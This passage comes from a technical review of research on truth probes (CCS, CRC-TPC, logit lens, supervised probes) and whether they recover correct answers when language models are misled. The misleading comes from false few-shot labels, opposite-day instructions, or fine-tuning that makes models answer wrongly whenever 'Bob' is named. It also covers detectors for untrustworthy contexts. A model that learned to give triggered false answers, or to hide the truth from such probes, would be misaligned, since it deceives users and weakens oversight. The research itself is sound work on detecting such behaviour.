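Fry and colleagues give random baselines for some of the same models, averaged over five datasets. On DeBERTa, CCS scored 77%, only slightly better than random, untrained probes, which scored about 73%. On GPT-Neo, a model similar to GPT-J, CCS scored 55%, slightly worse than the random probes' score of about 56%. On UnifiedQA, random probes scored about 63%, while CCS scored 69% with the encoder's activations and 83% with the decoder's.

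Nandi and colleagues' 100 random probes serve as a check on the misleading-prompt results, because the robustness of CCS would be unremarkable if almost any direction stayed accurate when the prompt changed. CCS's 80% accuracy on UnifiedQA is far above what Fry and colleagues' random probes reached even on clean prompts. Its 67% on the worst prompt for that model is only a few points above that level, so it is weak evidence that CCS had found anything special. On DeBERTa, the random probes fell below 31% along with everything else. Mentioning the wrong answer must therefore have changed the difference between the two activations along many directions, and a better search for one direction on clean prompts might not have helped.

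Random probes can't show what a successful probe is tracking. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and found at least 20 directions with similar accuracy. Removing the first one lowered the accuracy on UnifiedQA only from 92% to 91%. Burns suspected that these directions all sort the questions in much the same way. They may do so on clean questions but not on misleading ones, where a direction that follows the truth should give different answers from one that follows the expected output. Running the 20 directions on the four altered prompts would test this with little compute.

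### Insensitivity to the added text

Nandi and colleagues suggest that the probe responds to the part of the activations that most resembles its training examples, so the added sentence affects the model but not the probe. They don't conclude that the probe has access to the truth in any deep sense.

The way CCS classifies makes this plausible. Fry and colleagues show that the averaged probability is above 0.5 exactly when θ·(φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)) > 0, so that only the difference within a pair matters. The added sentence is the same in both members of a pair. If it changes both activations by the same vector v, then

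(φ(x⁺) + v) − (φ(x⁻) + v) = φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)

and the probe's answer stays as it was. The sentence can affect the probe only by interacting with the proposed answer, as the mention of the wrong answer evidently did in DeBERTa. UnifiedQA also seems to be an unusually favourable model. Roger put short distracting phrases such as "That's right!" after the answer, and CCS lost no accuracy on UnifiedQA but did much worse on the last layer of GPT-J.

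On the four prompts of 2023, a probe that tracked the truth and one that was merely insensitive to the added text would give the same answers, because the added sentence never changes what is true. Telling them apart requires added text that does change what is true. Suppose a passage says that a museum closes on Mondays, and the question is whether one can visit on Monday. The right answer is "No", but adding a notice of a special Monday opening would make it "Yes". The table gives the predictions for three kinds of probe, assuming that the model takes the notice into account and complies with a request for the wrong answer.

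| Added text | Right answer | Probe that tracks truth | Probe insensitive to added text | Probe that follows the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for the wrong answer | No | No | No | Yes |
| Notice of a special opening | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Nandi and colleagues tested only the first row. The third row is the most informative, because only a probe that tracks the truth would output "Yes" there. The distinction matters in practice because a probe that is unaffected by context is useless for checking an answer that depends on a document in the prompt.

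*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment close to the second row, but without misleading prompts. The experiment put a premise before each statement and measured how much the outputs of supervised and unsupervised probes changed on Llama-2 and OLMo, two families of open models. Even for probes fitted without premises, the outputs generally shifted in the right direction when the premise supported or contradicted the statement, but they also shifted in response to irrelevant text. For several of these probes on Llama-2-7B, random characters in place of the premise shifted the output about as much, on average, as the premise did.

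One of their unsupervised probes, a variant of CCS, was right 63% of the time on SNLI even though it hardly responded to the premises. Whether a statement in SNLI counts as true is supposed to depend on the premise, but the statement's wording alone is often enough to predict the label. Because the probe hardly used the premises, misleading ones could not have lowered its accuracy much, so stable accuracy would not show that it had detected the truth.

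In newer models, there is less reason to expect added text to leave a frozen probe unaffected. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) used labels to compute the difference between a model's activations for true and false responses to the same statement, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. In four chat models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, the passage changed the direction of this difference at every layer. The change was smallest in the middle layers and consistently larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed.

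## Few-shot examples with false labels

Few-shot prompting means putting worked examples of a task in the prompt before the question. For instance, a prompt for classifying film reviews might contain several reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and then a new review with no label. Models tend to continue the pattern, even when the labels are wrong. This makes false examples a much cleaner way to mislead a model than the absurd prefix of 2022, whose questions had nothing to do with the task.

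Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, compared prompts containing correctly labelled examples with prompts in which the labels were systematically swapped. In a two-label task, they labelled every good review "Negative" and every bad one "Positive". With more labels, they gave each class the label of another, so all the business articles in a prompt might be labelled "Sports". They tested eleven models, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, on fourteen text-classification datasets, running 1,000 prompts of up to 40 examples each for every model and dataset.

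After 40 examples that consistently swap the labels, a model that calls a glowing review "Negative" may be doing the task as the examples define it. Halawi and colleagues still count only the original labels as correct.

### Copying the swap or guessing

With 40 examples, GPT-J's calibrated accuracy, averaged over the fourteen datasets, was 65.5% when the labels were correct and 37.4% when they were swapped. Random guessing would also average about 37%, since six of the datasets have two labels, five have three, and the others have four, six and fourteen. So the second figure doesn't show on its own that GPT-J copied the swapped labels.

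Halawi and colleagues therefore computed a "permuted score" for tasks with more than two labels, which measures how often the model picks the particular wrong label that the examples prescribe. A confused model would spread its errors over all the wrong labels. GPT-J's permuted score rose steadily as they added examples and had doubled after 40, so the model was at least partly copying the swap. The 2022 prefix couldn't provide this kind of evidence because it didn't favour any particular wrong answer to the test questions.

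Copying a consistent swap explains only part of the loss, because GPT-J also did worse when each example had a random label. It scored about 15 points lower with random labels than with correct ones, compared with 28 points lower with swapped labels.

False labels also make newer models less accurate. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a model that reasons at length before answering classified sentiment much less accurately as the share of mislabelled examples grew.

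### The logit lens and the critical layer

To find out where in the model the false labels take effect, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, which gives a provisional answer at each layer. A model normally computes a score for every possible next token from its last layer's activations. The logit lens applies the same final step to an earlier layer:

scores at layer ℓ = W · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the activation vector at the prompt's final token after layer ℓ, LayerNorm is a rescaling step, and W is the model's matrix that turns vectors into token scores. The result is the answer the model would give if it skipped the later layers.

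In a two-label task, the logit lens works much like a linear probe whose direction is the "Positive" row of W minus the "Negative" row. But nobody fits this direction, with or without truth labels, so the lens is neither a supervised nor an unsupervised probe. It also has no sign ambiguity, because each row of W belongs to a known word.

Halawi and colleagues consider high accuracy more meaningful with the lens than with a trained probe, because a probe may find the right answer along a direction the model never uses. The lens finds it only along directions the model uses to produce its output.

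In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples. Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the one where the accuracy gap between the two first reaches half its final size. This was between layers 13 and 14 for GPT-J on all but two datasets, and around layers 13 to 17 for Llama-2-7B. After the critical layer, accuracy kept improving with correct examples and got worse with false ones.

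The similarity in the very first layers means little, because the model hasn't yet worked out an answer in either case. The important result is that accuracy with false examples rose before it fell on most datasets. The pattern depends somewhat on the prompt's wording. On one set of film reviews, GPT-J showed it with ten of fifteen prompt formats.

If the late layers lower accuracy, stopping before them should help. The table shows how much it helped, in percentage accuracy, for GPT-J, the smaller GPT2-XL and the larger GPT-NeoX.

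| Model | Correct labels, full model | Swapped labels, full model | Swapped labels, stopped early | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 65.5 | 37.4 | 47.7 (after layer 16) | 37% |
| GPT2-XL | 54.2 | 42.0 | 44.6 (after layer 30) | 22% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 (after layer 32) | 5% |

For GPT-J, the most favourable of the three models, the share recovered is (47.7 − 37.4) / (65.5 − 37.4) = 10.3 / 28.1, or about 37%. The gain for GPT-NeoX is smaller than the standard error of either score (about 1.5 points).

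That leaves almost 18 points unexplained for GPT-J. Stopping early lowers accuracy only slightly by itself, since with correct labels GPT-J still scored 64.0% after layer 16. Most of the remaining gap must therefore already exist at that layer. Some of it is probably help that the model can get only from correct examples. With random labels, the full model scored about 50%, not far above the 47.7% it reached with swapped labels when stopped early. On this reading, stopping early removes much of the harm from copying the swapped labels but can't supply the information that correct examples would have given.

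The logit lens could also be missing correct answers that a trained probe would find. It relies on middle layers representing answers the same way the last layer does, which may be less true of larger models. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) compared it with lenses trained separately for each layer. As models grew, the logit lens and the trained lenses ranked the components behind an output less similarly, although the logit lens still identified the strongest ones.

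Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used one such trained refinement, the Jacobian lens, on Qwen3-8B. They put a false fact in the prompt and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers while the model processed an answer that relied on the fact. These words appeared far more often than when the prompt contained no fact. But after the researchers fine-tuned the model on documents that treated thousands of such prompted facts as true, the words appeared no more often for a new false fact than for a true one. Middle layers can carry signs that something in the prompt is false, but training can remove at least the signs that this lens detects.

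### How false labels reach the output

Each layer of these models has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. Switching off only the attention heads in GPT-J's late layers raised accuracy with swapped labels to 47.6%, almost the same as removing those layers completely. Switching off only the feedforward networks gave 38.0%. The late layers therefore lower accuracy mainly by bringing in information from the false examples.

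Halawi and colleagues then looked for the individual attention heads responsible. Earlier research had identified "induction heads", which find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. The heads responsible would do something similar with categories. If the examples label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and the new item is beet, a "false induction head" attends to the labels of the other vegetables and makes "sport" a more likely answer.

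They scored every head on a toy task like the one with the vegetables, measuring how much more it attended to the labels of examples in the same class as the new item than to other labels. They then set the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J to zero. On the fourteen real datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by 38.9% on average and lowered accuracy with correct examples by only about one point. Removing five random heads hardly helped. The five heads make up about 1% of the total, and the researchers picked them without using the real datasets, so this is good causal evidence that they contribute to the gap, although about 60% of it remained after their removal.

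Late heads can do more than copy labels. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models addition examples in which every answer was one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. The models learned to answer 3+3 with 7. In the main accuracy tests, the required answer never appeared among the examples, so the models couldn't have copied it.

Ye and colleagues traced this behaviour to three groups of attention heads in Google's open model Gemma-2 9B. In their account, the model first computes the ordinary sum. At each example's answer, one group of heads records the mismatch between that sum and the number given. A second group, in later layers, carries this information to the new question and adds one, with each head contributing part of the change. A third group, in the last two layers, seems to combine the results.

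With 16 examples, Gemma gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with the outputs those heads produced after ordinary addition examples. The off-by-one answers fell to 0%, and the model got every ordinary sum right. The same replacement greatly reduced, but didn't eliminate, shifted answers to multiple-choice questions when each example gave the letter after the correct one.

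This changes the account of the late heads. They can carry a rule as well as a label, and they also help with honest tasks such as decoding a simple cipher, so removing them to make a model more truthful can make it worse at those tasks. The result also gives a reason to expect the right answer somewhere in the activations, since a model that gets its false answer by adding one to the true sum has to compute the true sum first.

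That argument doesn't cover false answers that need no such calculation. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight examples that all had the same label, then tested them on items for which the other label was correct. Accuracy was at most 12%. A model could produce this pattern by repeating the label without working out the answer. But Liu reports that in Llama-3.2-1B the logit lens was about 100% accurate in layers 9 to 11, before falling to 0% by layer 14.

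The 100% score could reflect a right answer that was then overwritten, or just a lens biased towards "dog" in those layers, since "dog" was the correct answer for every item. Accuracy was also about 100% in the same layers when the examples had balanced labels, and then fell to 49%, which makes a general bias towards "dog" plausible.

Liu's other experiments suggest that copying by a few heads isn't the complete explanation. Switching off the heads that most promoted the repeated label in Pythia-1B didn't reduce the effect. When the examples had assorted nonsense labels, four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those labels and less than 0.2% on the right answer, although there was no single label to copy. Different heads also seem to be involved when a prompt contains an opinion instead of examples. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that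 none of the ten heads most responsible for agreeing with the opinion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct met the usual criteria for an induction head.

### Why a probe in the middle layers might survive

If late attention heads bring in the false labels, a probe on an earlier layer could stay accurate while the output goes wrong, because it reads the activations before those heads act. This would fit the better results that Burns and colleagues got from the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA. It also suggests that the last layer, their default, is a poor choice for models misled by examples.

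The best layer to probe may depend on the kind of falsehood. In Llama-2-7B, Ye and colleagues found the attention heads that add one in layers 29 to 31, near the end of the model, whereas swapped labels began to lower accuracy around layers 13 to 17. A probe at layer 20 might therefore be early enough for the arithmetic task but too late for swapped labels.

None of this tests an unsupervised probe. The logit lens is applied just before the model answers, whereas CCS needs activations from texts that already contain an answer. CCS also has to find its own direction, and swapped labels make a wrong one especially easy to find. After swapped examples, the true label for a glowing review is "Positive", but the label that fits the pattern is "Negative". In a two-label task, every contrast pair likewise contains one true answer and one false answer that fits the examples. A refitted probe could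 therefore track whether an answer fits the examples instead of whether it is true, as it could when the prompt endorses a wrong answer. It could still get a perfect score once someone chose the sign that gave the higher accuracy.

### A supervised test with partly false examples

The closest experiment with actual truth probes is by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained four kinds of supervised probe, one of which was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, on simple statements labelled true or false, on topics such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B while the model processed answers to multiple-choice questions.

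Bao and colleagues took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and had the probes score the correct answer and one incorrect answer to each. The questions came with no examples, with five correct examples, or with two correct examples followed by three incorrect ones. The probes separated true from false answers almost equally well with the partly false examples and the fully correct ones, and generally better with either than with no examples. The paper shows these scores only in a graph, without exact figures.

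Bao and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to the truth of the final question and answer, with the examples serving as context. They connect this with the finding that early layers are insensitive to false examples. Their choice of layer 12 is consistent with that finding, because it comes just before the layers where Halawi and colleagues saw the accuracy curves for true and false examples diverge in Llama-2-7B, an older model of about the same size.

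But Bao and colleagues don't report whether the false examples made Llama's own answers worse. The effect may have been small. Three wrong answers to different multiple-choice questions don't give the model much of a rule to copy, and even 40 examples with half the labels swapped lowered GPT-J's score by only about 12 points. If Llama answered as well as before, the probes weren't tested on a misled model. The experiment shows that frozen supervised probes can stay accurate with some false text in the prompt, but not that they do so when the model is misled.

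A probe with a stable score may still not be highly reliable. In a separate test without false examples, Bao and colleagues sampled Llama's answers to trivia questions, 55.3% of which were correct. Their best probe classified 80.3% of the answers as true, and 64.1% of those were correct. The probe therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the false ones.

### CCS itself remains untested

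No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested CCS with false few-shot examples. The closest work is the experiment in which Schouten and colleagues tested probes, including unsupervised ones, on statements preceded by premises. They also labelled some premises "incorrect" instead of "correct", to test whether the probes' outputs depended on the prompt's label or on the model's own estimate of whether the premise was true. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the outputs depended more on the label for the instruction-tuned version than for the original. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with its own evaluation. If so, false examples might affect probes more in chat models than in the older models that Halawi and colleagues mostly used.

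A fairly simple direct test would be to fit CCS and fix its sign on prompts without examples, then apply the frozen probe at every layer to prompts with correctly labeled examples and to prompts with swapped labels, while recording the model's own answers. Datasets with more than two labels would help to separate truth from pattern-matching. Suppose the examples label business articles "Sports", and a contrast pair offers "Business" and "World" for a new business article. A probe that tracked truth would still choose "Business", but one that tracked only the pattern would have no basis for choosing, whichever sign it had, because neither answer fits the pattern.

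## Models fine-tuned to give wrong answers when "Bob" is named

Prompts with false examples mislead a model only partly, and copying is hard to distinguish from confusion. Mallen and colleagues avoided these problems by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a plausible but wrong rule when it names Bob. They then tested whether a probe fitted on Alice's questions could find the right answers to Bob's. The best supervised probe mostly could, and CCS did moderately well. But when they fitted CCS on both characters' questions together, it was only slightly better than the model's own wrong answers.

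### Alice, Bob and twelve datasets

In the addition dataset, the model judges whether a proposed sum is correct. When the prompt names Alice, it should accept only the right sum. When the prompt names Bob, it should instead accept only a sum whose first digit is one too high. For 45 + 33, it should accept only 78 with Alice and only 88 with Bob, so it should reject 95 in both cases.

Four more datasets cover subtraction, multiplication, squaring and modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). The other seven cover capitals, which hemisphere a place is in, its population, who wrote a book, science questions, the sentiment of reviews, and whether one sentence follows from another. Mallen and colleagues used eight base models: six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plus Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each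 dataset.

These models are misled in that a word in the prompt makes their answers less accurate. However, they learned to give false answers in training, and the name "Bob" isn't itself a false claim. They therefore resemble a model that has learned errors from its human raters more closely than the earlier cases do.

These models are also a fairly easy case for a probe. The fine-tuning data gave correct answers whenever the prompt named Alice, so the model had to keep the ability to work them out. In the addition task, it may need the true sum to apply Bob's rule, much as Gemma did when it learned to add one to every sum. A model trained to give wrong answers in every context might not need to compute the correct ones.

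Mallen and colleagues compared seven kinds of linear probe. Three were supervised probes on ordinary activations: logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis and difference-in-means, whose direction runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. Two more, versions of logistic regression and difference-in-means, used labeled contrast pairs. The other two, CCS and CRC-TPC, were unsupervised.

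### How much of the truth the probes recovered

In the main test, Mallen and colleagues fitted each probe on easy questions in Alice's contexts, where people can check the answers and the model is truthful. They then applied the probe, without refitting it, to hard questions in Bob's contexts. This imitates the situation where a truth probe would be most useful, when nobody can verify the answer and the model's output is untrustworthy.

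They report the result as the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of the model's own output, scored against the truth, when the prompt names Bob. The ceiling is the same measure when the prompt names Alice. If the floor is 0.53 and the ceiling is 0.87, a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 recovers (0.70 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53), or half, of the gap. The table converts the main figures back into AUROC.

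| Source of the answer to Bob's hard questions | Labels? | Fitted on | Gap recovered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own output | – | – | 0% | 0.53 |
| CCS | Unsupervised | All contexts | 15% | 0.58 |
| CRC-TPC | Unsupervised | All contexts | 36% | 0.65 |
| CCS | Unsupervised | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| CRC-TPC | Unsupervised | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Supervised | Alice's easy questions | 75% | 0.79 |

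The supervised probe recovered even more of the gap, 89%, when the test questions were no harder than the ones it was fitted on. So the change from Alice to Bob reduced this probe's performance less than the change from easy to hard questions did.

A model that always followed Bob would score 0 on questions where the two characters disagree. The floor is 0.53 because the test also includes questions on which Bob's rule happens to give the right answer, so a floor near 0.5 doesn't mean the model was guessing on Bob's questions. This mix of questions makes low scores ambiguous. A probe that copied Bob's answers would recover about 0% of the gap, and one that ranked the cases at random (an AUROC of 0.5) would recover about −9%. CCS recovered 15%, which is not far from either. Telling these two failures apart requires testing only on questions where the characters disagree.

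### Trusted contexts or all contexts

An unsupervised probe needs no labels, so you can fit it directly on the questions you care about, including those the model answers wrongly. Fit this way, CCS recovered 15% of the gap and CRC-TPC recovered 36%. Both did better when Mallen and colleagues fit them without Bob's contexts.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found the same pattern in BTLM-3B, a transformer, and Mamba 2.8B, a recurrent network of similar size that carries a compressed state from token to token instead of attending to all earlier tokens. They trained each model on eleven of these tasks. Probes fitted on Alice's easy questions reached an AUROC above 0.70 on Bob's hard ones, but CCS and the related clustering method did worse when fitted on all the contexts. The study shows that the pattern extends to new models, but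 it isn't an independent check of the method, because Belrose worked on both studies and the code was nearly the same.

The better results for CCS depend on knowing which contexts to trust, and anyone who knows that probably doesn't need CCS. The model answers truthfully in Alice's contexts, so its own answers to easy questions there could serve as labels for a supervised probe. The supervised probe on contrast pairs recovered 75% of the gap, compared with 54% for CCS. CCS did worst without knowledge of which contexts are trustworthy, which is when it would be most useful.

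Mallen and colleagues found that the unsupervised probes rarely switched to tracking Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and that their accuracy in trusted contexts predicted their accuracy in untrusted ones. This counts in the probes' favour, because the most dangerous kind of probe would score well on every question that people can check and then follow the model's errors on the rest, and no test on the checkable questions would expose it. An unsupervised probe that was poor on Bob's questions tended to be poor on Alice's too, so a small labelled sample from Alice's contexts would usually have been enough to reject it.

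Most probes trained on Alice's questions still tracked the right answer on Bob's, whereas a probe that had learned to track the model's output would have given Bob's wrong answers. This suggests that the activations represent the right answer separately from the output, at least where training has given the model a use for both. Alice is always right, however, so these results don't show whether the probes track the truth or what Alice would answer.

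### Layers and wording

The separation between truth and output was clearest in the middle layers, which fits the evidence from false examples that late layers are responsible for much of the shift to the wrong answer. Mallen and colleagues chose a layer without using Bob's questions. They took the "earliest informative layer", the first one at which AUROC minus 0.5, measured on held-out questions of the kind used for fitting, reaches 95% of its maximum over all layers. If the best layer scores 0.90, this is the first layer to score at least 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. Choosing a layer this way requires some labels, even when the probe is unsupervised.

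EleutherAI, the research group behind the Bob models, later published a failed attempt to improve on CCS that shows how much this rule helps. Its method, VINC-S, looks for a direction that combines up to four properties: statements vary widely along it, paraphrases score alike, the two members of a contrast pair get opposite scores, and, where labels exist, true and false statements are separated. The team fitted it with many different weightings of these properties on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. At the earliest informative layer, nearly every weighting that included the variance term worked about equally well.

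Averaged over all layers, the scores were lower and the best weightings differed slightly. The top one reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for supervised difference-in-means and 0.611 for CRC-TPC. The best weightings all rewarded variance and gave no weight to the central requirement of CCS, that a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Including that requirement lowered the scores. The effects were small, but they agree with what Schouten and Bloem found when they removed each half of the CCS loss on Amazon reviews.

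EleutherAI also notes that using contrast pairs puts any probe at a disadvantage on these models. The fine-tuning taught the model to produce an answer at the end of the prompt. Contrast pairs use activations from one token later, after the experimenter has supplied the answer, and the model wasn't trained on what to do there. This can't be the main reason for the weak unsupervised results, since the best supervised probe also used contrast pairs.

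Prompt wording could matter even more than the layer. When Mallen and colleagues used a mixture of prompt templates with Mistral 7B, the share of the lost accuracy that CCS recovered fell from 67% to −1%, leaving CCS no more accurate than the model's own answers for Bob.

Prompts that don't mention Bob can also change an unsupervised probe's accuracy. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, had Mistral 7B judge claims, many of which played on common misconceptions. The unsupervised method CRC-TPC was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% accurate when the prompt began with instructions to a careful professor who avoids common myths, although the model's own accuracy fell from 72% to 65%. A supervised probe scored 81% with either prompt, so the wording evidently affected whether an unsupervised method would find the truth, but not whether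 a linear probe could recover it.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's contexts without finding the right answers. As Paulo and colleagues describe the method, it collects a probe's outputs from every layer into one vector x and fits a bell-shaped distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, to these vectors for Alice's easy questions. It then measures how unusual a new case is by

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

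In the original study, this kind of detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, far better than any probe did at finding the answers. But a search for the word "Bob" would score 1, and the detector may have picked up changes caused by the name rather than by the untruthful answer. Such a warning is still useful, because users then know when not to rely on the output.

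### Whatever stands out most

A likely reason why Bob's contexts hurt the unsupervised probes is that the CCS loss contains nothing specific to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this in a simple way. Take any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question mentions a fruit. Now let the probe output

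p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is also zero, and no truth probe can have a lower total loss. The probe's averaged answer is then h. The proof shows that such a solution exists, but not that a linear probe can represent it or that training will reach it.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested it on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it film reviews with the usual contrast pairs and added one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised probes classified sentiment well without these words, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. CRC-TPC sorted the reviews by the random word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some of which identified the word with 100% accuracy. Supervised logistic regression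 could still classify the sentiment, so the activations still contained that information.

Since the random word appears in both members of a pair, it can distract the probe only by interacting with the proposed answer. Laurito and colleagues explain that the model can represent combinations, such as "positive" followed by "Banana". Simplified a little, their account gives the difference within a pair as

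φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻) = d + s·t + r·u + noise

Here s is +1 if "positive" is the right answer and −1 if it is wrong, and r is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The vector d is the average difference between the two answer texts, t is the effect of being right, and u is how much the random word changes the effect of the answer word. Subtracting the means removes d, which is the same for every pair, but leaves t and u. If t and u are perpendicular and the random words are unrelated to the sentiment, the variance is |t|² along t and |u|² along u, apart from the noise. CRC-TPC therefore finds the truth if t is longer than u and the random word if u is longer.

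The character's name in the Alice and Bob contexts could have the same effect as the random word. When the probe is fitted only on Alice's questions, the name never varies, so the mean subtraction removes its effect along with d. When Bob's questions are added, r varies, and a probe might sort the questions by name. Within Bob's contexts, such a probe would not consistently rank true answers above false ones, so its AUROC would be close to 0.5. This fits the low scores of 0.58 and 0.65 and the finding that the unsupervised probes rarely tracked Bob's answers, since a probe that followed the name would track neither the truth nor Bob's answers on his questions.

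This explanation is an inference that no published experiment appears to have tested on the Bob models, and other explanations are possible. Using all contexts probably also adds more hard questions, for which the model may represent the right answer less clearly. The probes may also partly track Bob's answers, even if they rarely track them more closely than the truth. It would be easy to check whether the outputs of the CCS probes fitted on all contexts vary with the names, and this would help show what the probes were sorting by.

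### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues proposed a remedy called cluster normalisation. They average the two activations in each pair, group the pairs by these averages with a standard clustering algorithm, and normalise each group separately. Each average combines a right answer with a wrong one, so it shouldn't indicate which is which, but it reflects what the two share, such as the word "Banana". Within the "Banana" group, r is always +1, so subtracting the group's mean removes r·u.

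The table gives their percentage accuracy for Mistral 7B on film reviews, first with random words and then with a fictional expert's randomly chosen opinion of each review.

| Added to the prompt | CCS | CCS, clustered | CRC-TPC | CRC-TPC, clustered | Logistic regression (supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Expert's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

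Clustering helped a lot in three of the four comparisons, though the supervised probe stayed well ahead. For the Bob models, an experimenter wouldn't need a clustering algorithm, because the names already define the groups. They could subtract the means separately for Alice's and Bob's questions and refit CCS. A rise in AUROC from 0.58 towards 0.71 would support the explanation above. Bob's answers would still be a possible distraction, because they vary from question to question within his contexts.

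The remedy may not work on more realistic prompts. Canavan and colleagues tried it on their mathematics problems, in which a professor agreed with one of two solutions, and found no appreciable gain for CCS or CRC-TPC. The prompts may explain the different results. Laurito and colleagues' expert calls every review either "positive" or "negative", which creates two obvious groups, whereas the professor gives a different number for each problem, so a clustering algorithm has much less of a shared pattern to find.

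Probes can also follow a distracting feature that nobody added deliberately. Canavan and colleagues tested this with fact-checked statements by politicians and other public figures, which have separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the predictions of all methods except a group that combined many principal components matched political leaning better than correctness. A probe trained on labeled examples of simple number comparisons failed in the same way as the unsupervised ones, so labels from an unrelated easy task don't guarantee that a probe will track correctness.

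### A character who is wrong only about companies

Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the Bob set-up, but without fine-tuning. The task was to say which of two topics a short text was about. They gave three worked examples in the prompt, in which a character answers correctly about an album but wrongly about two companies. They also stated in the prompt that she dislikes capitalism and always avoids the answer "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers set each probe's sign using the other half, where the character is truthful.

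On Chinchilla, the CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, but almost half gave the character's wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. CRC-TPC stayed accurate. It is debatable, though, whether the CCS probes were wrong. Each test text ended with a statement that the character "says" one of the two choices, and given her habits, this statement is more plausible when it names the wrong choice. A probe that classified texts by the plausibility of that statement, and not by topic, would also give her wrong answers.

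Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on three smaller models and got a different result. They also measured the models' own answers. On texts about companies, the prompt lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 96% to 39% and Llama-3-8B's from 97% to 17%. Guessing would score far higher than 17%, so Llama was mostly following the character. Yet CRC-TPC, refitted on the misleading prompts, was 100% accurate on Mistral for companies and for other topics. Most CCS probes were also highly accurate. A few were at chance, but none were near the 0% expected of a probe that followed the character.

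This is one of the clearest cases of an unsupervised probe staying accurate while a prompt with false examples misleads the model, and it partly fills the gap left by the few-shot studies. However, the task was easy, and the result may not hold for larger models. Laurito and colleagues think their results most likely differ from those of Farquhar and colleagues because of model size, since Chinchilla is ten times as large as Mistral and may represent the character's opinion more prominently.

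The contrast with the Bob models suggests that misleading a model may not in itself make probes less accurate. In the company experiment, as with the absurd prefix of 2022, the same misleading text preceded every question, so the probe could not use it to separate the questions. In the Bob experiment, the name changed between questions. If mixing the names lowers accuracy, CCS should work better when fitted on Bob's questions alone than on Alice's and Bob's together.

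## Opposite-day instructions, false premises and long conversations

Asking UnifiedQA for the incorrect answer reversed most of its answers but hardly affected a frozen CCS probe. In newer chat models, a similar instruction or a long conversation can reverse a probe's scores. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report several such reversals in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They mostly used a supervised probe but also tested CCS, which was less accurate than the model's own answers in some conversations.

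### A probe that reverses on opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues wrote yes-no questions for Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google, about basic science and about the model itself. "Yes" was the right answer to half of them. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at the answer word. With no other text in the prompt, a supervised probe (logistic regression) learned to separate right answers from wrong ones.

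They then placed a short scripted exchange before held-out questions. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's reply follows the instruction by denying that it is opposite day. Two reversed examples follow, in which the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and the Earth is larger than the sun.

The frozen probe separated right from wrong answers cleanly before this exchange and much less well after the instruction. After the two examples, it scored the wrong answers higher than the right ones. Gemma's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, far below what guessing would give, so the model was following the instruction. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and results for Qwen3 14B were similar but noisier.

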